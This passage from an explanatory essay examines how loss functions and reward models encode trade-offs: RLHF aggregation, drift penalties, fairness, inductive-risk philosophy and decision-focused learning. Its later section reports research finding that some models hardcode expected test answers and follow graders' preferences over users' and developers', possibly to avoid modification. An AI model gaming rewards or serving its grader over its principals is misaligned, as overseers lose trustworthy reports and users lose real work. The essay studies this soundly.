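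Siththaranjan and colleagues' main experiment used a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not include which instruction a rater had followed. The researchers tested whether reward models scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chat model into misbehaving. They also trained a version that gives each answer a distribution of scores, and ranked answers either by an overall score or by the score at the distribution's 1st percentile.

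| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, overall score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

An answer that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other gets a wide distribution, so it places lower in the cautious ranking. Ranking this way roughly halved the failures of the standard model trained on both kinds of data, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. The experiment tested only the rankings, not chat models trained on them. Developers who know which instruction each rater followed can use a simpler remedy and train two reward models. Meta did this for Llama 2, with one model for helpfulness and one for safety.

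### How much benefit comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far the result can fall short of the best average benefit. In their model, each answer has a benefit to each user between 0 and 1. Users choose between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, where an answer's score is its benefit to that user multiplied by a number β. If users pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, β is about 4.6. A method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case and with unlimited data.

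If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6. In the worst case, then, users get only 43% of the benefit they could have had.

Suppose one special answer is worth 1 to 18.7% of users and nothing to the rest, while every other answer is worth 0.1 to the majority and nothing to the minority. The minority picks the special answer 99% of the time, but the majority picks against it only 61% of the time because its preference is weak. Across all users, every pair splits 50 to 50, so the comparisons don't reveal which answer is special, even though its average benefit is 0.187 and that of each other answer is 0.081. The information disappears because the logistic curve flattens out. A difference in benefit of 0.1 moves a choice 11 percentage points away from even, but a difference ten times as large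 moves it only 49 points.

RLHF does worse than this minimum. When the chat model can give any answer, RLHF's distortion at the same β can exceed 2.34, but not the square of that, about 5.5. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves exactly 2.34. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, so it would choose the brief answer in the election above. Nash learning has the better guarantee, but the Borda rule makes the better choice if the brief answer's supporters would be almost as happy with the medium one and the brief one is useless to everybody else.

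### The penalty for drifting

Developers rarely train a chat model on the reward alone, because it would learn to exploit the reward model's errors. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and maximise

average reward − λ × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability/original probability) over the new model's answers. The best policy under this rule multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

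The table applies this to the 51-to-49 split, with a reward gap of 0.04. It shows how often the tuned model gives answer A.

| Original model gives A | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 14.2% | 85.9% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 99.8% |

With a strong penalty, the tuned model mostly repeats the original model's habits, which came from its training text and not from the raters, while with a weak one, almost all its answers follow the preference of even a 51% majority. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, and stress that it can happen even if the reward model is perfect. Sun and Shen's defence doesn't cover this stage, because the size of the gaps between scores matters here as well as the order of the scores.

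Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the best policy gives each answer as often as people prefer it. On two small language models, a version of this method reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. But matching preferences in this way can satisfy fewer people. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, giving everyone A satisfies 51% of them. Drawing A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time satisfies only about 50%, because each person gets her preferred answer by chance. Variety helps someone who wants to see several suggestions, but it doesn't direct B to the people who want it.

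A limit on drift can also make RLHF's worst case far worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve a popular answer, C, that the original model almost never gives. The reward model is therefore fitted mainly to how A and B do against C, and it ranks B above A because a tiny minority loves B, although A benefits people much more on average. The limit rules out C, so the chat model gives B. In cases like this the distortion grows exponentially with β, while the earlier guarantee for Nash learning still holds. The construction requires the compared answers to look very different from the original model's answers. Developers often draw the compared answers from that model, and the size of the worst loss in that case is still an open question.

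### Averaging over people

A method that maximised average benefit perfectly would still weight each group by its size, as any average loss does. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues showed in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) that repeatedly minimising such a loss can change these weights. People who get poor service leave, so the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the service gets worse for those who remain.

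In the simplest example, one group needs a prediction of 1 and another a prediction of −1, and the system minimises average squared error. With equal groups it predicts 0, and both have a loss of 1. Suppose a fraction e^−loss of each group stays for the next round, and equal numbers of new users join both. If chance makes the split 51 to 49, the prediction moves to 0.02. The larger group's loss falls to 0.96 and 38.3% of it stays, while the smaller group's loss rises to 1.04 and 35.3% stays. The gap widens until the system serves only one group. The equal split could be stable under squared error if users were less sensitive to errors, but it is never stable under absolute error, because the best prediction is then the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size.

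Hashimoto and colleagues also tested a text autocomplete system trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They paid 1,000 people to type tweets with its help, then asked how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. The alternative to averaging raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight loss for the majority. Because the researchers simulated the departures and assigned people to a dialect by giving them tweets to copy, the study shows how the spiral could happen but not that it has happened.

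Their alternative doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. It picks a threshold η, ignores every case with a loss below it, and minimises the average of (loss − η)² over the rest. This protects any sufficiently large group that is doing badly, but it also protects a batch of typing errors or malicious data, because those have high losses too.

The average also has a principled defense. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone who had an equal chance of being anyone in a society would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. Always putting the worst-off group first can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose 99% of users have a loss of 1 and 1% have a loss of 5. Under a strict worst-group rule, a system that gives everyone a loss of 4.9 would be better. Averaging the squares of people's losses is a compromise that gives more weight to those who are badly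 served, but the first system still has the lower average, at 1.24 against about 24.

### Rewards for groups and individuals

A chat model can give different answers to people who want different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe a method that extends the guarantee of Nash learning to many overlapping groups at once, using one comparison per person. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the drift limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1, so almost nothing is lost.

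The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served of six groups, the average distortion (lower is better) was 1.08, compared with 1.28 when Nash learning chose one policy for everybody and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but left several groups worse off than random serving would have. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a held-out sample of the ratings, and the method has to know each person's groups both in training and in use. Many people would not want to give a chat service that information, such as their age.

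Other methods adapt to individual users. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes systems that represent each user with a few numbers, estimated from a handful of that user's choices, and use those numbers to adjust a shared reward model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several methods that question users directly. Work on distributions of scores has also continued, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry formula is a special case of that approach. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three goals that such methods can serve: presenting a range of reasonable views, adopting a view on request, and matching the spread of views in a population. It leaves open how to sample people and combine their judgements.

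No leading laboratory appears to have said publicly that it fits separate reward models to different groups of users. But the laboratories' chat services let users write standing instructions and can remember earlier conversations. If a user has written that she wants brief answers, and that instruction is shown to the raters and included in the reward model's input, her preference is no longer hidden and doesn't have to be averaged with other people's. These features don't help the student who has never heard of Pell Grants and so can't ask for them.

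## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares ten convenient defaults, the preference each one implies, and what happened when designers used or replaced it.

| Default | Why it was convenient | Preference it implies | Behaviour | Remedy and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in sales forecasts | Linear equations give the answer, and forecasts add up | One unit too many is as bad as one too few | Forecasts aim at the average, so a shop that loses more on missed sales stocks too little | Quantile loss, which needs the shop's costs |
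| Squared error in weather maps | Simple to apply to millions of numbers | A faint storm everywhere is better than a full storm in the wrong place | Blurred maps and weak cyclones | An altered loss, with slightly worse short-range rain, or sets of forecasts, which take more computing |
| Quadratic costs in control | One formula gives the controller | Too high is as bad as too low | Equal corrections in both directions | Lopsided costs and firm limits, which need a fresh calculation at every step |
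| Weighted sums in driving rewards | Easy to add up and adjust | Enough progress makes up for a crash | Nobody measured how often the trained cars crashed | Realistic crash penalties, which may stop software from learning to drive |
| Discount factor | Finite sums and steady convergence | Every step of delay costs the same fraction of a reward | Agents neglect distant rewards | A higher factor, which needs more data and computing |
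| Clipped rewards in Atari games | One learning rate suits every game | A ghost is worth no more than a pellet | Agents maximised how often they scored | Pop-Art, which did worse in 25 of 57 games |
| Division by answer length | Steadier training | A long wrong answer is better than a short one | Wrong answers grew longer | Division by a constant, which makes updates noisier |
| Equal costs for image labels | No table of costs to fill in | Every confusion is equally bad | An app labelled two Black people as gorillas, for disputed reasons | Thresholds based on costs, which need accurate probabilities |
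| Cross-entropy on the next word | Text needs no labelling | A wrong dose is as bad as a wrong synonym | Plausible falsehoods | Penalties for wrong answers, which need a chosen confidence level |
| One reward model for everyone | Reinforcement learning needs a single number | How often people prefer an answer matters more than how strongly | A model trained on mixed ratings preferred the harmful answer to a quarter of trick prompts | Separate models, which need information about the raters |

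Most of these defaults give different kinds of error equal weight. Equal weights usually simplify the mathematics, and a designer who knows nothing about the users has little reason to weight one error above another, though one who knows them would rarely choose equal weights.

All ten defaults also judge a system by an average or a sum. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, argue that this is another default, and that researchers have little reason to keep it beyond "technical convenience and historical precedent". Suppose one system has a loss of 1 every day, and another has no loss for 99 days and a loss of 100 on the hundredth. Their averages are equal, but a bank would probably also look at the average over the worst 1% of days, which is 1 for the first system and 100 for the second.

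### Where the evidence is strong

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed only the loss. These include the retraining of GraphCast, the Pop-Art tests on Atari games, and the comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO. However, Dr. GRPO removed two divisions at once, so that comparison doesn't fully separate their effects.

In the other cases, the link between loss and behaviour is inferred. For language models' falsehoods, the inference rests on a proof and an analysis of incentives. For driving rewards it rests on calculations, and for Google Photos on common engineering practice. Trials of insulin pumps changed the cost function along with much else, so their results don't isolate its effect.

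The evidence is best where the stakes are lowest. Researchers can freely test a loss function that produces rambling wrong answers in a laboratory, because those answers harm nobody. It would be much harder to justify giving people with diabetes an insulin pump that uses a plain quadratic cost function just to measure how much worse it performs.

### When full probabilities are enough

Users can correct a bad default afterwards if they make the decision themselves and the system gives them accurate probabilities for everything the decision depends on. This works for the shopkeeper's stock, the doctor's pneumonia patients and the town in the path of a storm.

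A system that acts leaves less room for correction than one that outputs a probability. An insulin pump delivers a single dose that already reflects a trade-off between high and low glucose. A game-playing agent that has learned to pursue pellets doesn't output a probability that someone could use to make it pursue ghosts instead. Designers have to change the training or the cost function, or limit what the system can do, for example by setting a maximum dose.

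Language models complicate this division because they start as predictors, but readers see only the words sampled from their predictions. A reward model can predict people's choices perfectly and still leave out how much they care, and later adjustments can't recover that information if the comparisons didn't measure it.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the polio vaccine

Philosophers argued about the same division between predicting and deciding in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out to show that ethical judgements belong to scientific method itself, not just to the choice of what to study. His argument has three premises:

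- Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
- Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough.
- How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug would be worse. If this reasoning is right, no rule for accepting hypotheses is neutral about values, and neither is a loss function that produces a single answer.

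Rudner also complained about a convenient default, the 5% significance level that statisticians commonly use to test hypotheses. It limits how often they reject a hypothesis that is true. He quoted a textbook that said the usual levels had become established "without any rigid theoretical justification". A scientist who uses 5% for both the drug and the buckles treats very different mistakes as equally serious.

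The premise that evidence never gives certainty is hard to dispute. The premise about the seriousness of mistakes follows from the threshold rule that applies to the fire alarm. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a scientist should accept it only when its probability is above 99.9%.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the remaining premise, that scientists accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist is 99% sure that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be enough for a veterinarian who wants to inoculate a monkey, but not for a physician with a child to protect. Whether the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, one of them gets bad advice. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for those with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded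 that the scientist should report the probability and let each of them decide. This is essentially the argument for adjustment after training.

Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admitted that his view does not resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving a degree of confirmation. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, points out that later writers often present Jeffrey as simply recommending that scientists report probabilities, when he said only that the argument seemed to lead to that view and that the view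 had "great difficulties".

The cases support Jeffrey about thresholds. A hospital and a clinic that weigh missed cases differently can share one network for reading X-rays, and each can set its own threshold. But Rudner's reply is stronger for trained systems than it was for Jeffrey's idealised scientist, because a trained system's probabilities come from minimising a loss on limited data. Log loss and the Brier score ranked the complacent and nervous forecasters differently, and a penalty for unreliable forecasts of extreme winds made forecasts of ordinary winds less reliable. Someone therefore has to decide which errors in the probabilities matter most. That decision usually matters less than the choice of threshold, since every proper scoring rule rewards the true probabilities and the differences between the rules' rankings shrink as the model improves.

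Probabilities also have to reach people in a form they can use. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion partly by examining the form in which scientists must communicate their results. Suppose a designer, perhaps thinking only of layout, makes an alarm display the risk of fire to the nearest 10%. A risk of 4% then appears as zero, although the householder in the earlier example should call the fire brigade when the risk is 1 in 1,500.

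### Values in the design of a classifier

Philosophers have since become less committed to the idea that science should be free of values, a shift that *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) dates to the years after 2000. They now disagree mostly about where values enter, and several have taken up that question for machine learning.

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, locates value judgements mainly in the costs of different errors. A bank that turns down a reliable borrower loses a customer, and one that accepts an unreliable borrower may lose its money. The evidence doesn't determine how to weigh these errors, so the modeller has to consider how much risk the bank is willing to take. However, Karaca argues, partly in agreement with Jeffrey, that measuring how well the finished model fits the test data involves no such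 judgement. One gap in this account is that it takes the costs from the model's intended users, in this case the bank, although the applicant also has something to lose.

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues more broadly that values also enter through design choices inside the learning algorithm. Sterkenburg thinks part of this argument is too quick, because social values don't necessarily settle the choices that the data leave open. Designers may have beliefs about the subject that help them choose.

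Sterkenburg's example is a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. They limited the patterns it could learn using what they knew about images, such as that a feature detector useful in one part of a picture is probably useful in others. But they trained the network on squared error because the number of misread digits gives gradient descent no useful slope, not because the evidence required it.

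Gauss chose squared error because it was easy to analyse, not to express a view about shopkeepers or hurricane victims. His choice still affects them when engineers adopt it without checking how prediction errors would harm them. When we say that a loss encodes a value, we are therefore describing its trade-offs and not accusing whoever chose it.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in 2022. He argued that reward is not the optimisation target of agents trained by reinforcement learning, meaning that they don't generally seek reward for its own sake.

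Suppose engineers press a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press makes the robot's recent behaviour more likely. Training strengthens the computations that led to the press, which might include recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. If the robot has never thought about the button, training can't strengthen that thought, so the robot may end up caring about tidy rooms, or about nothing that we would call a goal.

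Some researchers reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who care about friends and food. Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that goes with it during training, such as reaching the bin. Turner concludes that designers should think of a reward function as a tool for shaping the system, not as a statement of how good each outcome is.

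The cases support much of this. Designers set a low discount factor because they don't trust their estimates of the future, and a low crash penalty because a learner has to keep learning through many early crashes. It would be wrong to read either number as a statement of what those designers valued. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, Turner later criticised the strategy of writing what we want into a loss function and then getting an AI to care only about that loss. He argued that each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

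But a loss can shape behaviour without becoming anyone's goal, as when squared error led GraphCast to forecast faint storms. So a loss can "encode" a preference without the system holding it as its own. The word can describe the trade-off in the formula, or it can mean that training pushes the system's behaviour towards that trade-off, as far as its data and design allow.

How close a loss comes to being a goal depends on the system. The tank's regulator computes the correction with the lowest cost, so its cost function is close to a goal in the ordinary sense. A line fitted to sales data has no goals. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states that an agent aims for from the metric that measures its success. For instance, a thermostat aims for 20 degrees, while its owner may judge it by the heating bill. After training, an agent still chooses actions but no longer learns from the metric.

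### Do language models seek reward?

Language models are a harder test for Turner's argument because they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. He acknowledged in 2025 that training could therefore strengthen their existing thoughts about reward. He still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a system that mainly pursues the reward signal.

Much of the evidence that people cite against him concerns models exploiting badly specified tasks, for example by writing a test's expected answers into their code instead of solving the problem. Such a model may not be pursuing the reward signal at all. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) tested how often leading models behave this way, and warns that exploitable rewards may reinforce bad habits that spread to other situations. That is a good reason to fix the rewards, but it doesn't show what goals the models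 have.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes closer to testing the motive. A model that pursues its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the task itself, as long as the grader rewards doing the task. The researchers therefore used invented documents to give a model opposite beliefs about what graders prefer, then measured the difference in its behaviour. If the model behaves differently when it believes graders like short answers than when it believes they like long ones, its belief about the grader is affecting its behaviour.

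They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, and to the open model gpt-oss-120b. Models trained by reinforcement learning without safety training tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. The tendency grew during o3's training on some coding and alignment tasks. Training gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards also strengthened the tendency.

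These findings count against a broad version of Turner's claim, since the grader's wishes clearly influenced these models, but they don't refute his narrower prediction. OpenAI notes that a model may value a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both. The main tests also used models without the safety training that released products receive. One contributor to the discussion in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that a model that always sought reward would be less trustworthy than the ones people use every day, while another thinks the evidence for reward-seeking keeps growing.

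The choice of loss matters more if some models do learn to please their graders. A model that tries to work out what its grader wants will also look for the grader's mistakes, whereas a robot that has learned to like tidy rooms may still behave well after its reward button breaks.

### Training on the true cost

An obvious response to all these problems is to train on the cost that matters. Decision-focused learning does this by scoring each prediction on the decision it leads to. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas gave the approach a standard form in Smart "Predict, then Optimize", first circulated in 2017. Their loss is the cost of the decision the prediction leads to, minus the cost of the best decision.

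Suppose a driver can choose between a road that always takes 20 minutes and a bridge whose time depends on the traffic. Light, medium and heavy traffic are equally common. A model predicts the bridge times with a straight line, so its predictions for the three traffic levels must be evenly spaced.

| Traffic | Actual minutes by bridge | Line with the smallest squared error | Decision-focused line |
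|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 0 | −15 |
| Medium | 15 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Heavy | 80 | 70 | 50 |

A driver who uses the least-squares line to choose a route takes the road in medium traffic and loses 5 minutes. The decision-focused line has more than twice the total squared error, 1,531 against 600, but a driver who uses it always takes the faster route because its errors don't change the decision.

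The true cost is difficult to train on, for the same reason as the number of misclassified images: its slope is almost always zero. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore trained on a convex substitute that is never below the true cost. With two routes, if the faster one saves d minutes and the model predicts a saving of e, the substitute is

max(0, d − 2e).

In medium traffic the bridge saves 5 minutes, but the least-squares line predicts that it loses 15, so that line's substitute loss is 5 + 30 = 35. The decision-focused line has a substitute loss of zero in all three conditions. So even people who want to train on the true cost end up using a loss chosen partly for mathematical convenience, though this one is closely connected to the decision.

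However, the predictions may be useless for anything else. Every straight line that brings the substitute loss to zero here predicts a trip time of −15 minutes or lower in light traffic, which nobody could show to a passenger or use to set a fare.

The driver also gains nothing from decision-focused training if the model is flexible enough. A model that predicted each traffic level separately would minimise squared error by predicting 10, 15 and 80, and the driver would always choose the right route. In 2023, Elmachtoub, Henry Lam and colleagues proved more generally that, with enough data, predicting first gives better decisions than training on the decision if the model can represent the truth, and worse ones if it can't. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's simulations of routes through a grid, the advantage of their decision-focused method grew as the true travel times departed further from the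 linear model.

Real systems rarely match either condition exactly, since their models are imperfect and their data are limited. For the X-ray networks, training with the doctors' weighting of errors gave worse results than applying that weighting after training. *Misaligned by Design* relates this to a repeated finding in fairness research that training an unrestricted predictor and then adjusting the decisions often works better. But weighting some classes more heavily is cruder than training through a route planner, so the X-ray result isn't a direct test of decision-focused learning.

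Training on the true cost is therefore not always the best choice. A simple model that will support one stable decision is a good candidate for decision-focused training. A flexible model with plenty of data, or one whose predictions many people will use, should usually learn to predict first. In both cases, the designers should evaluate the results on the true cost, even when it makes a poor training loss.

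### Asking people what an error costs

All of this assumes that somebody knows how bad each kind of error really is. Few doctors could say how many times worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy, but they may be able to say how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer. If they would do at most ten, they should do a biopsy when the risk of cancer is above 10%, which implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

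People can also choose between classifiers that make different numbers of each kind of error. In 2019 Gaurush Hiranandani and colleagues showed how to use these choices to work out how much worse a person considers one kind of error than the other. Each choice rules out part of the range of possible ratios. If the ratio lies between 1 and 1,000, five consistent choices can narrow it to within about 25%.

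But people aren't always consistent. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives, one with a certain outcome and one that was a gamble. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as 400 people dying. So a designer who asked the public about lives saved would build a different system from one who asked about deaths.

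Inferring costs from what people do avoids the problem of wording, but it can mistake a habit for a considered preference. Every linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost, so an observer can always find a cost function that fits the habit. A system that learned its costs from doctors who miss too many cancers might set the cost of a missed cancer lower than the doctors themselves would.

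Designers often don't need an exact threshold. If one doctor would treat pneumonia at a risk of 1% and another at 4.8%, they disagree only about patients whose risk falls between those figures. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed plotting the benefit of a medical test at every reasonable threshold. If one test is better at all of them, doctors can choose it without agreeing on how to weigh a missed case against an unnecessary treatment.

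Where the disagreement does matter, averaging people's answers won't settle it, because the result depends on which error we use as the unit. Suppose one person considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, and another considers it one-ninth as bad. The average of 9 and 1/9 is about 4.6, which means treating anyone whose risk is above 18%. If we instead ask how many times as bad a false alarm is as a missed case, the same two people answer 1/9 and 9. The average is again 4.6, but now it means treating only those whose risk is above 82%.
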